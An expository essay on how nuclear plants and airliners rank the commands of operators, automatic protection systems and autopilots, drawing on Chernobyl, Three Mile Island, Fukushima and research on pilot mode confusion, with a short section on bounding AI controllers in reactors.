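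The most important violation concerned the operating reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod capacity remained in the core. The rules required the operators to shut down the reactor if the margin fell to the equivalent of 15 rods, but the operators let it fall further. They thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, extra boiling became more dangerous and an emergency shutdown could increase the power.

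The control room had no convenient display of the margin either. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it each time, and became unreliable around the time of the test. No automatic protection acted on the result. The operators at Three Mile Island had also needed a quantity that was not displayed on their panel.

INSAG-7 gave more weight to the design mainly because of new information about a flaw in the control rods. Soviet experts had not mentioned the flaw in Vienna, and Western analysts appear to have been the first to suggest it publicly. Staff at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered it in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told other plants and promised changes, but made none. INSAG-7 considered the rods' effect probably decisive, though it could not establish with certainty what had started the surge.

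They also withdrew some of their charges against the operators. In 1986, for example, they had written that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. They still thought the operators had acted with very poor judgement, above all in changing the test when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. They also thought the 11 hours without emergency cooling, which did not affect the accident, showed how lightly the plant treated its protections.

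### Who may stop a protective action

A rule that operators must never override automatic protection would have saved the core at Three Mile Island but not the reactor at Chernobyl, where the disabled protections made little difference and the emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse. An automatic shutdown triggered by a falling reactivity margin might have helped at Chernobyl, but only if it had acted while enough control rods were still in the core.

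Engineers concluded from both accidents that a plant should decide beforehand who may stop a protective action. A useful rule must also specify the conditions for stopping it and when it must be restored. At Chernobyl, the staff had the Chief Engineer's approval to block the emergency cooling, but the system then stayed off for hours when the test didn't require it. At Three Mile Island, operators had no clear criterion for judging whether the reactor had enough water to do without injection. Nuclear engineers also use a stricter rule, under which a protective action must run to completion once it has started.

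Soviet designers had often left decisions about automatic protection to the operators. The low-water protection at Chernobyl needed different trip levels at different reactor powers. Its designers had operators switch between them with a key because automatic switching could shut down the reactor unnecessarily. The Soviet commission thought an automatic solution was feasible and that the designers had put keeping the plant running ahead of safety. It quoted representatives of the RBMK's scientific managers, who admitted that nuclear safety "cannot be based on instructions". They wanted reactors to shut down automatically at critical limits, with no way for staff to deliberately switch off the protection.

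According to INSAG-7, the Soviet authorities then prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while an RBMK was producing power, and required two keys for any bypass. They also put a numerical display of the reactivity margin in the control room. These measures did not fix the flaw in the old shutdown system, so engineers replaced the control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast-acting rods that could sharply reduce the reaction in less than 2.5 seconds.

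## Ranking commands in nuclear plants, 1980 to today

Nuclear engineers have done more than most engineers to decide in advance whose command should prevail. They build the ranking into the equipment, so that it doesn't depend on a crew remembering a procedure under stress. This works well for a pump that should run whenever the reactor needs water, but it is much harder for a valve that must be open in one accident and closed in another. Valves of that kind cut off a cooling system at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and for hours the people in charge thought the system was working.

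### Actions that run to completion

The basic rule, that a protective action must go to completion once it has started, predates the Three Mile Island accident. It appears in IEEE 279, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issued in 1968 and revised in 1971. Under the standard, returning the equipment to normal then takes a deliberate act by an operator. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) summarises the standard's definition of a protective function as everything from sensing a plant condition to finishing the action.

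IEEE 603, whose first full edition appeared in 1980, applied the same rule to safety systems more broadly, including their power supplies. IEEE has since withdrawn the older standard (NRC, 1999), but American regulations still let plants with construction permits issued from 1971 to May 1999 meet either standard. Plants with older permits may keep to the terms of their original licences.

The rule prevents problems caused by trips that reset themselves. An injection pump that starts on low pressure soon raises the pressure, which ends the start signal. If the pump then stopped, it might have to start repeatedly, which can burn out a large motor. Engineers therefore add a latch, a circuit that holds the signal and keeps the pump running until somebody resets it.

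IEEE 603 expressly allows deliberate operator intervention and devices that protect the equipment itself, such as a motor's overload cut-out. The rule guards against flickering signals and accidental stops, but it would not by itself have prevented the crew at Three Mile Island from cutting back the injection.

### The first minutes of an accident

Designers also decide how long a plant must cope without help from its operators. When they calculate whether a plant would survive an accident, they may count ("credit") an operator's action only if the crew would have enough time to take it. American practice has traditionally allowed no credit for the first ten minutes or so, while Britain and Germany generally use 30 minutes. If the core would need water within five minutes, the pump must therefore start automatically.

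The delay gives a crew time to notice the problem, work out what it is, agree on a response and carry it out. An American Nuclear Society standard, ANS-58.8, sets minimum times for diagnosing the event and for making the necessary adjustments. Plant owners who want credit for a faster response have to justify it, for example by timing crews in a simulator. The 10- and 30-minute delays are cautious round numbers, and real crews often act sooner.

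The weakness of the convention is that it governs what designers may assume but doesn't stop operators from touching the controls. The Three Mile Island crew cut the injection about four and a half minutes into the accident. Analysts who give operators no credit for actions in the first ten minutes usually also assume that they do no harm in that time. To rule out such harm, designers have to limit which commands can reach the equipment.

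### The priority module

Computer screens made it more urgent to rank commands. On an old control panel, each switch had its own wires to its own pump or valve. At a digital workstation, an operator can command equipment all over the plant from one screen, and a single software fault could send commands just as widely. In 2007 the NRC published interim guidance, known as ISG-04, on how to combine such commands safely.

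The guidance distinguishes safety-related equipment, which must meet strict standards of design and quality, from the ordinary equipment that runs the plant from day to day. Both may send commands to the same pump. A priority module, a small device in front of the pump, receives all the commands and passes on the one with the highest rank. The module must itself be safety-related.

A safety-related command that puts the equipment in its safe state always ranks highest. A command that cancels a safe-state command ranks lower, even if it comes from safety-related equipment. Ordinary workstations can reach safety equipment only through the module, and they must not be able to suppress a safety function. They can bypass one (disable it deliberately) only if the safety equipment has determined that this is acceptable.

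Resetting a safety command from an ordinary workstation is acceptable only if the safety system can automatically detect that the commanded action is complete. If an operator has to judge this, the NRC wanted the reset to come from a safety-related control, because nothing else would prevent an accidental or inappropriate reset.

For example, an injection pump whose safe state is running can receive a start command from the safety system, a stop command from an operator at an ordinary workstation, and a start command for routine work from an ordinary automatic controller. The designer has ranked the operator's command above the controller's.

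| Safety system | Operator | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | Off |
| – | – | Start | Runs |
| – | Stop | – | Off |
| – | Stop | Start | Off |
| Start | – | – | Runs |
| Start | – | Start | Runs |
| Start | Stop | – | Runs |
| Start | Stop | Start | Runs |

The pump runs if the safety system orders a start, or if the controller orders a start and the operator has not ordered a stop.

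This table breaks the completion rule. If the safety system starts the pump while the operator is ordering a stop, the pump runs, as it should. But when the pressure recovers and the safety signal ends, the module moves to the third row and switches the pump off. A latch fixes this by making the module treat the safety signal as present until an operator resets it from a safety-related control.

But the latch also creates a mode. When there is no safety signal and an operator has ordered the pump to stop, the pump is off before an accident but runs after one. An operator who doesn't know that the latch is set will think the stop button is broken. Even a module that ranks commands perfectly can surprise people this way, so the control room also needs to show when the latch is set.

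### Testing every combination

The NRC wanted designers to test a priority module with every possible combination of inputs and check every output. The three inputs in the table give eight combinations, and the reset, a fourth input, raises that to 16. Each combination can occur with the latch set or clear, so there are 32 cases. If a module remembers past inputs, the NRC also wanted designers to test every possible sequence of inputs or justify leaving some out.

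Such testing is practical only for simple devices. Twenty on-off inputs give about a million combinations, which a machine running 1,000 tests a second would finish in under 18 minutes. Forty inputs would take it about 35 years. The requirement therefore pushes designers to keep the device that settles conflicts very simple, even if the computers that send it commands are complicated.

The NRC had another reason to keep complicated software out of the module. Plants can have a backup system, built differently from the main digital one, in case a software error disables all copies of the main system at once. The backup's commands should join after the main system, so that the same error cannot block them. If the module ran on the main system's software, the error could disable the module too and block the backup's commands.

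ISG-04 also calls for two operator actions to issue any command from a workstation. For example, the operator requests a function, the screen asks whether to proceed, and the operator answers "Yes". The NRC intended this to prevent stray clicks and faulty touchscreens from moving equipment, and said it did not protect against operator error. An operator who wrongly believes that a reactor is too full will confirm the command to stop the pump.

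### When no position is always safe

The guidance includes a case that its ranking cannot settle. An auxiliary feedwater line carries water to a steam generator when the normal supply fails, and it passes through the wall of the containment building. A valve on the line must be open if the steam generator needs water to cool the reactor, but it must be closed to seal the building if radioactive material might escape through the line.

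The rule "safe state first" does not settle which command should take priority when the main safety system orders a valve open and the backup orders it closed, because both may look like safe-state commands. The NRC acknowledged that the right priority was not obvious and treated it as a question about how the plant operates, outside the scope of the guidance. It asked applicants to explain their ranking in detail and told its reviewers to consult experts on the systems involved.

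That was reasonable, since no general rule about digital equipment could settle what a particular plant needs in a particular accident. But the module guarantees only that the equipment follows the ranking, whether or not the ranking is right. This gap affects more than one valve, because keeping a reactor cool and sealing it off can conflict in other systems too.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

That conflict arose at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactor had two isolation condensers, which could cool it without pumps. Steam rose from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed, and drained back by gravity. Each condenser had four main valves, two inside the containment and two outside. On standby, only one of the outer valves was closed, and opening it started the cooling.

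On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck at 14:46 and the reactor shut down automatically. At 14:52 rising pressure automatically started both condensers. The condensers cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped both at about 15:03. They then used one condenser in short bursts, opening and closing its outer valve to keep the pressure steady.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes stopping the condensers as following procedure, which limited the reactor's cooling rate to protect its metal from stress. Several operators instead told the Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) that they had stopped the condensers to check whether the falling pressure meant a leak. Either reason would have been sensible at the time. The American standard IEEE 603 also allows such cycling, since it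 permits manual control of individual equipment after the initial protective action is complete.

The operators last closed the valve at about 15:34. Within minutes the tsunami flooded the building and disabled the batteries and the emergency diesel generators, which had powered Unit 1 since the earthquake cut off its mains supply. The loss of power triggered a circuit designed to detect breaks in the condensers' pipes. A break outside the containment could drain the reactor and release radioactive steam, so the circuit would close all four valves if it detected one. Its designers had also made it send the closing signal if it lost its own power, on the principle that a failed detector should produce the safe result.

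The valves needed electricity to move, so how far each one closed depended on which power supply failed first. Investigators could not determine how far the valves inside the containment had closed. Even so, the Japanese government's Investigation Committee concluded in its *Interim Report* (2011) that the condensers had lost almost all their cooling function soon after the tsunami.

Hardly anyone realised this at first. The control room's indicator lights had gone out, and according to the committee none of the operators on duty had ever used the condensers in a real emergency. Managers in the plant's emergency centre, in a separate building, assumed that the condensers were running. A water gauge briefly started working again, and at 17:15 engineers in the centre estimated from it that the water would fall to the top of the fuel in about an hour, but the managers didn't conclude that the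 cooling had stopped.

At about 18:18 some battery power returned, and lights showed that both outer valves of one condenser were closed. One of them normally stayed open, so the operators suspected that the protective circuit had closed it. They opened both valves and saw steam coming from the condenser's vent, but the steam soon stopped. They worried that the tank had run dry, which could damage the tubes, and closed one valve again at 18:25.

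The committee found that the emergency centre did not realise the condenser was off again. At 21:19 a faulty gauge gave a reassuring but false reading of water above the fuel. The plant's director, Masao Yoshida, did not begin to doubt that the condenser was working until shortly before midnight, more than eight hours after the tsunami, when a reading showed very high pressure in the containment. Inspectors later found both of the condenser's tanks still more than half full.

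The protective circuit in effect put sealing the pipes ahead of cooling the reactor. That makes sense if a pipe has broken, but much less if the detector has merely lost power, because losing power also disables most other ways of cooling the reactor. The designers treated both cases alike, and no display showed the crew which had occurred.

A rule that left the valves where they were when the power failed might have helped, but less than it first appears. The condenser would still have been off, because the operators had just closed the outer valve. But the valves inside the containment would have stayed open, so reopening the outer ones at 18:18 would probably have restored the cooling. Later calculations suggest that the water level was already at or near the top of the fuel by then.

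Knowing earlier that the valves had closed could have mattered more. The committee criticised the emergency centre and company headquarters for failing to suspect that the loss of power had closed them, since engineers know this kind of fail-safe design well. Had they recognised it in the afternoon, they could have given priority to pumping in water by other means, although success was far from certain in a dark, flooded plant. The episode supports showing people which command is in force more strongly than it supports any particular ranking of commands.

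Unit 1 was decades older than ISG-04, so the accident did not test priority modules. Under the guidance, however, loss of power to a workstation or controller should not start or stop equipment unless the plant's safety analysis covers the consequences. This provision helps only if analysts have considered the event that occurs. Japan's analysts had not planned for a long, simultaneous loss of mains, generator and battery power.

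### Digital control rooms in 2025 and 2026

The NRC revised ISG-04 in 2009 and later closed it as a separate document. According to the agency's status list, *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, its contents went into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152. That revision, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*, took effect as final guidance in July 2023.

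Regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC accepts, and plants may propose others. The binding requirement for new applications has been the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition and took comments until 17 February 2026. In September 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a policy group, compiled a timetable that gave 30 October as the planned date for the final rule.

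The main addition in the 2018 edition concerns common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. It requires designers to address any such failure that could defeat a safety function. The NRC proposed to make only that requirement binding and to treat the standard's suggested methods as guidance, partly because it had recently approved more flexible ways of assessing the risk.

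Safety systems should also behave predictably. In its 2022 draft of the revised guide, the NRC explains that a predictable system always produces the same output signals from the same inputs. The NRC also recommends a watchdog timer, an independent device that detects when a processor has frozen and puts its output into a predetermined safe state. Like the circuit at Fukushima, a watchdog protects the plant only if someone has chosen that state correctly.

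NRC staff review control-room displays and controls against *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) develops guidance for reviewing how faults in digital equipment affect operators, a subject close to the problem at Fukushima, where operators worked with failing instruments.

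### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence can be predictable in this narrow sense, because a neural network whose settings no longer change can always give the same output for the same input. It is hard to know in advance whether all those outputs will be acceptable, because a network that reads hundreds of plant measurements has too many possible inputs to test. In a joint report in 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators stated that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, according to FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*.

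The regulators suggested limiting what the AI could affect by having conventional systems control its inputs and outputs, dividing it into small modules with well-defined jobs, and monitoring it continuously. People would then trust the whole arrangement rather than the AI alone.

Engineers are already working to give AI a larger role. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Idaho National Laboratory announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA on PROMETHEUS, a project to demonstrate an autonomous, AI-driven reactor. In its wider programme, which aims to cut nuclear operating costs by more than half, the US Department of Energy envisages AI with humans in the loop.

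A priority module could enforce part of the regulators' approach by treating an AI controller as another ordinary source of commands. The AI could then run the injection pump for routine work but could not stop it during an emergency. For a valve like the one on the auxiliary feedwater line, someone would still have to work out beforehand when other commands should override the AI's.

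## What research found about pilots and modes, 1989 to today

In the late 1980s, as airlines bought aircraft with flight management systems and with computer screens in place of dials, researchers began to study how well pilots understood the automation. They found that even experienced pilots often misunderstood it, usually without serious consequences.

### What surprised pilots

Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for a 1989 NASA report. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

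Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out how the automation surprised them (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). About two thirds of the 135 who replied said it still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages.

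Many of the stories concerned descents. Pilots could set the autopilot's altitude on a keyboard unit, used to program the whole route, or on a panel of knobs, used for immediate changes. As a safeguard, the altitude on the panel took priority over the programmed one. If the pilots forgot to set a lower altitude on the panel, the aircraft flew past the point where it was programmed to start descending. Some pilots learned about this rule only when the aircraft failed to descend.

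Another 28 reports described indirect mode changes. For example, if a pilot selected a climb so steep that the aircraft went outside its speed range, the autopilot dropped the selected climb rate and switched to a mode that protected the speed.

Sarter and Woods next had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and the researchers included events likely to expose misunderstandings.

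Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, drives the throttles forward to take-off power. A pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or they will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it did so only because that pilot believed it was standard procedure. Most of these pilots did not know that the autothrottle could reverse their command.

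Late in the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display. The crew of Flight 401 had similarly needed to notice that a light and a label were absent.

The experiment had only twenty volunteers, and several of the tests were questions. A pilot who answered those badly might still cope in the air. But the experiment also suggested that surveys understate the problem. One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't discovered.

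### Going wrong by doing nothing

Sarter and Woods noted in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that earlier research on mode errors had mostly looked at simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Mode errors on these devices require the user to act, and the user usually sees the result quickly. An autopilot also changes mode without the pilot selecting the new one, so pilots can make an error by failing to step in, and the effects may not appear for some time. Pilots can't watch the mode display continuously, so they have to predict a change to catch it as it happens.

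Even a pilot's own inputs can have hidden effects. Sarter and Woods counted three ways to put an Airbus A320 into "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits programmed into the route. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within about 200 feet of its previous target. They thought a crew had unknowingly entered the mode this way before a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

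Pilots could hardly have learned every such rule. A study by NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules governing changes between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. According to Aviation Today, the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises were most likely when automation acted without an immediate instruction and gave weak feedback to users who did not fully understand it. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which could leave little time to recover. Still, most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences, partly because pilots and airlines found ways to work around them.

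Both researchers later ran a full simulation with A320 pilots and published it in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. Because its systems did more by themselves, pilots also had more chances to intervene late or not at all.

### Looking without understanding

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and the psychologist Christopher Wickens recorded where pilots looked, which none of the earlier work had done. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eyes. Afterwards they took a test of how well they understood the automation.

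In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a study of 20 pilots. At one point, the researchers put the aircraft into a cruise mode that would not begin the programmed descent. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. The researchers also showed false mode labels, and very few of the pilots who looked at them took corrective action.

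Throughout the flight, pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. This is reasonable because a wrong altitude, unlike a wrong mode label, can itself be fatal. But the mode display may show a problem before the altitude does.

The nine pilots who looked at the label needed to know what it meant for the descent, though a brighter label might help pilots who never look at it. Mumaw and Billman warn against judging awareness from eye movements alone, because people can stare at a display while thinking about something else, or notice a change without looking directly at it. They consider the right control action the best single evidence that a pilot has noticed and understood.

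Two pilots share the monitoring, but most eye-tracking research has studied them individually. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis tracked the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews. He suggests that some of the monitoring investigators call inadequate may be a problem of both pilots watching the instruments in parallel. If so, telling each pilot to look harder may achieve little.

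Pilots' own reports describe automation surprises in ordinary airline flying. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a year of reports to a US confidential reporting system and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers were the first to notice 63% of the course deviations.

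Only ten of the 234 crews reported that the surprise was an unexpected mode change itself. Many others probably noticed a wrong altitude or speed that a mode had caused, so this figure does not measure how often modes caused surprises. Human errors in operating the automation led to about two thirds of the surprises with an identifiable cause, and about half of those errors occurred while pilots were trying to follow air traffic control instructions. Fewer late changes to a flight's clearance might therefore prevent some surprises without any change to the aircraft.

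### Is "loss of mode awareness" an explanation?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has long objected to explaining accidents by a crew's loss of awareness. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "loss of situation awareness" (no longer knowing what is going on around you) often just relabel an error. An investigator infers from a missed mode change that the crew had lost mode awareness, then cites that loss to explain why they missed it. No evidence could prove this explanation wrong, and the investigator is judging the crew in hindsight.

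Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that substantial experimental evidence supported situation awareness, and that researchers could measure it separately from performance and use it to predict performance. Sarter and Woods had already conceded part of Dekker's point in 1993, when they called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes. They wanted researchers to study those processes, such as how people direct their attention and imagine what will happen next.

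The reply works well for experiments. A researcher can ask pilots which mode will come next before anything goes wrong, and the 2007 study could distinguish pilots who had looked at a label from those who had not. Dekker's objection is stronger against accident reports, because investigators seldom have such evidence. In those reports, "the crew lost mode awareness" often means only that the crew were wrong about the mode.

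Dekker instead asks how the crew's understanding made sense to them at the time, given their colleagues, equipment and training. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) applies this question to an accident in which old systems interacted in a way that no training or documentation covered. Urging pilots to be more aware of their modes would not have helped that crew, because they had no way to learn what the automation would do.

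### Two reviews and two rules

The FAA reviewed the problem after a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 while its pilots and autopilot were working against each other. Specialists from the FAA, NASA, Europe's aviation authorities and US universities spent two years on the review. Their report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), examined 24 accidents and serious incidents in detail, along with many reports from pilots.

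The team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it worked. Kathy Abbott, the team's co-chair, said that pilots learned to handle the automation mostly on the job and took about a year to become competent, according to David Learmount of *Flight International*. Some confused crews switched the autopilot on, hoping it would restore their flight path, while others were reluctant to switch it off.

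Airbus aircraft were involved in 13 of the 24 events and Boeing aircraft in six. This does not show that Airbus designs were more dangerous, because the team had picked events in which automation mattered and the counts are not adjusted for how much each type flew.

Hansard (1997), the record of Britain's Parliament, gives the number of recommendations as 51. According to FlightGlobal, they included updating autopilot standards and checking new flight decks for features that make mistakes more likely. Two certification rules later addressed these points.

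The first, 14 CFR 25.1329, covers autopilots and related systems on large aircraft. The FAA revised it in 2006, for the first time since 1964. The cockpit must now show the current mode, any mode that is armed (ready to take over when some condition is met) and any automatic change of mode. A switch's position does not count as showing the mode, because the system may have since left the mode the switch selected.

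The rule also requires that each pilot have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, and that disconnection set off a light and a sound. If a pilot overrides the autopilot by force without disconnecting it, the autopilot must not create a hazard, though designers have some freedom in how they achieve this. Until March 1996, European requirements prevented pilots from disconnecting the autopilot by force alone during an automatic go-around (an abandoned landing), so that only a deliberate disconnection would interrupt the go-around.

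The second rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013 and covers cockpit equipment more generally. Equipment behavior that matters to the flight must be predictable and unambiguous, and the design must let the crew intervene. The equipment must show crews the effects of their actions when safety depends on knowing them. As far as practicable, it must also help crews manage mistakes that designers can reasonably expect.

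Requiring a display does not ensure that pilots notice it. The FAA's guidance on 25.1329 suggests drawing attention to a newly active mode for about ten seconds, for example with a flashing box. Boeing aircraft already drew a temporary green box around a new mode, but Boeing researchers found in 2004 that pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*). Both rules also apply mainly to new designs, and airliners stay in service for decades.

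The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a government and industry committee, updated the 1996 review with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It studied accidents, incident reports and observations of ordinary flights, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers. On the ordinary flights, pilots routinely dealt with malfunctions and other risks that never became accidents.

The group found that pilots were still making mode errors and sometimes relied too heavily on automation. It recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback in the long term. Two months before the group published its report, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco after its crew wrongly expected the autothrottle to maintain speed.

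### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Engineers can look for some of these traps before an aircraft flies. They write down the automation's rules and a simplified version of what a pilot believes about them, then have a computer search for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

The classic example, which NASA researcher Everett Palmer described in *Oops, It Didn't Arm* (1995), comes from a simulator of the MD-88 airliner. After an abandoned landing, the crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in the altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot began to level off. Almost at the same moment, the captain turned a wheel that set the rate of climb. The autopilot switched to the new rate of climb, which cancelled the level-off, and did not arm it again. The aircraft went about 500 feet too high.

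Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Palmer later analysed the autopilot's logic to show how designers could spot such traps. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, then showed that a program could find this trap automatically. Here is a simplified version of the comparison.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the captain believes |
|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 feet and starts the climb | Climbs, with level-off armed | Climbing, and will level off at 5,000 feet |
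| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Starts to level off, so level-off is no longer armed | Climbing, and will level off at 5,000 feet |
| Captain changes the rate of climb | Climbs, with level-off not armed | Climbing, and will level off at 5,000 feet |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | Level at 5,000 feet |

In the second row the captain has missed a mode change, but it does no harm because the aircraft is still going to level off. The captain's belief becomes false in the third row, but the mistake doesn't show in the aircraft's path until the fourth.

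Rushby used model checking, in which a program tries every possible event in every state the system can reach and checks whether a given condition always holds. The condition here was that whenever the captain expects a level-off, the autopilot must be armed for one, carrying one out or already holding the altitude. If the program finds a sequence of events that breaks the condition, it stops and prints the sequence.

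Engineers can then change the design and run the search again. They might make the autopilot rearm the level-off whenever the captain turns the wheel. But so close to 5,000 feet, it might immediately start levelling off again instead of climbing at the new rate. The captain has given two conflicting instructions, and someone still has to decide which should take priority.

The captain in that example misunderstood how the autopilot worked. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) analyse a case in which even perfect knowledge of the system would not have been enough. Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a wet night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing. At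 just under 40 the cruise control took over again with a jolt, and he lost control of the car, with no other traffic nearby.

Pressing the accelerator had overridden the cruise control without switching it off. The controls looked the same whether the system was waiting to resume or was on with no active speed setting, and no light showed the difference. Even a driver who knew every rule of the system would have had to remember what happened ten miles earlier to know which state it was in. Andre and Degani therefore compare the machine's states with what the user can see, and treat it as a design fault if the user has to rely on memory to predict what the machine will do next.

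The same approach works at least partly on larger systems. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot system. According to Rosenkrans, the team found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored and unintended side effects.

These searches are thorough only within the models that analysts give them. If the analysts misjudge what pilots believe, the program may miss a real source of confusion or report one that would confuse nobody. It can show that a confusing sequence is possible, but not how often it will happen or whether a tired pilot will read a correct label. It would not flag the display that nine of the 747 pilots looked at without understanding, unless the analysts had built that misunderstanding into their model of the pilot.

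### Displays that are harder to miss

Since pilots' eyes are already busy, Sarter and her colleagues tried other ways to announce a mode change. In one study, instructor pilots flying a desktop simulator wore small wrist devices that vibrated when the mode changed without a command. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the pilots noticed nearly every change, even when they were busiest. Visual signals at the edge of their view also helped, but the pilots missed a considerable number of them.

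The vibrations did not distract the pilots from flying or from watching for other aircraft. Pilots could also tell two kinds of mode change apart by which side of the wrist vibrated, and misread only seven of 168. But a typical airliner has about 25 modes, and pilots can't easily distinguish that many by vibrations on the wrist. A vibration is better suited to making a pilot look at the display, which then has to show what the aircraft will do.

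Boeing researchers tried to simplify that explanation. Rosenkrans describes a design they presented that would cut the modes to seven, covering everything from taxiing to landing. The display would show what the aircraft is doing, with words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", instead of labels whose rules pilots have to memorise.

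## Who has the last word in flight: pilot or protection, 1988 to 2025

When airliner designers put computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, they had to decide what should happen if a pilot commanded something that could stall the aircraft or break it. Clearer displays help pilots understand their automation, but they don't settle that question. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers read its movement and send electrical signals to the elevators and ailerons. This arrangement, called fly-by-wire, also allows the computers to reduce or block a command. Airbus designed its computers to block dangerous commands, while Boeing designed those on the 777, which entered service in 1995, to resist such commands but let the pilot override them.

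### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both use envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle or load. Airbus sets hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the aircraft is in "normal law", its standard set of control rules. Boeing's limits are soft, so a pilot can exceed them by pushing or pulling hard enough on the controls.

Load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, in units of g, so level flight is 1g. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

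| | Airbus A320 in normal law | Boeing 777 in normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | At most 67°; returns to 33° if the pilot releases the stick | No fixed limit; beyond 35° the wheel pushes back, and the bank returns to 30° if the pilot lets go |
| Load factor | −1g to 2.5g, or 0 to 2g with flaps extended | No fixed limit; more g takes a harder pull |
| Angle of attack | Stops just short of the stall, even with the stick fully back | No fixed limit; near the stall the column gets heavier and shakes |

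The 67° bank limit follows from the load limit. A steeper turn needs more lift to stay level, and a level turn at 67° produces about 2.5g, the load that certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand without lasting damage. The angle-of-attack limit varies because the stalling angle changes with speed and flap setting. Past a certain threshold, the A320's stick directly sets the angle of attack, and holding it fully back gives the largest angle allowed. Another function, alpha floor, applies full engine power.

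Airbus argues that hard limits let a pilot use the aircraft's full safe performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or overloading the wings. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes protection as the third barrier against losing control, after the autopilot and an alert crew. It protects crews who lose track of their situation as well as those who need to manoeuvre quickly.

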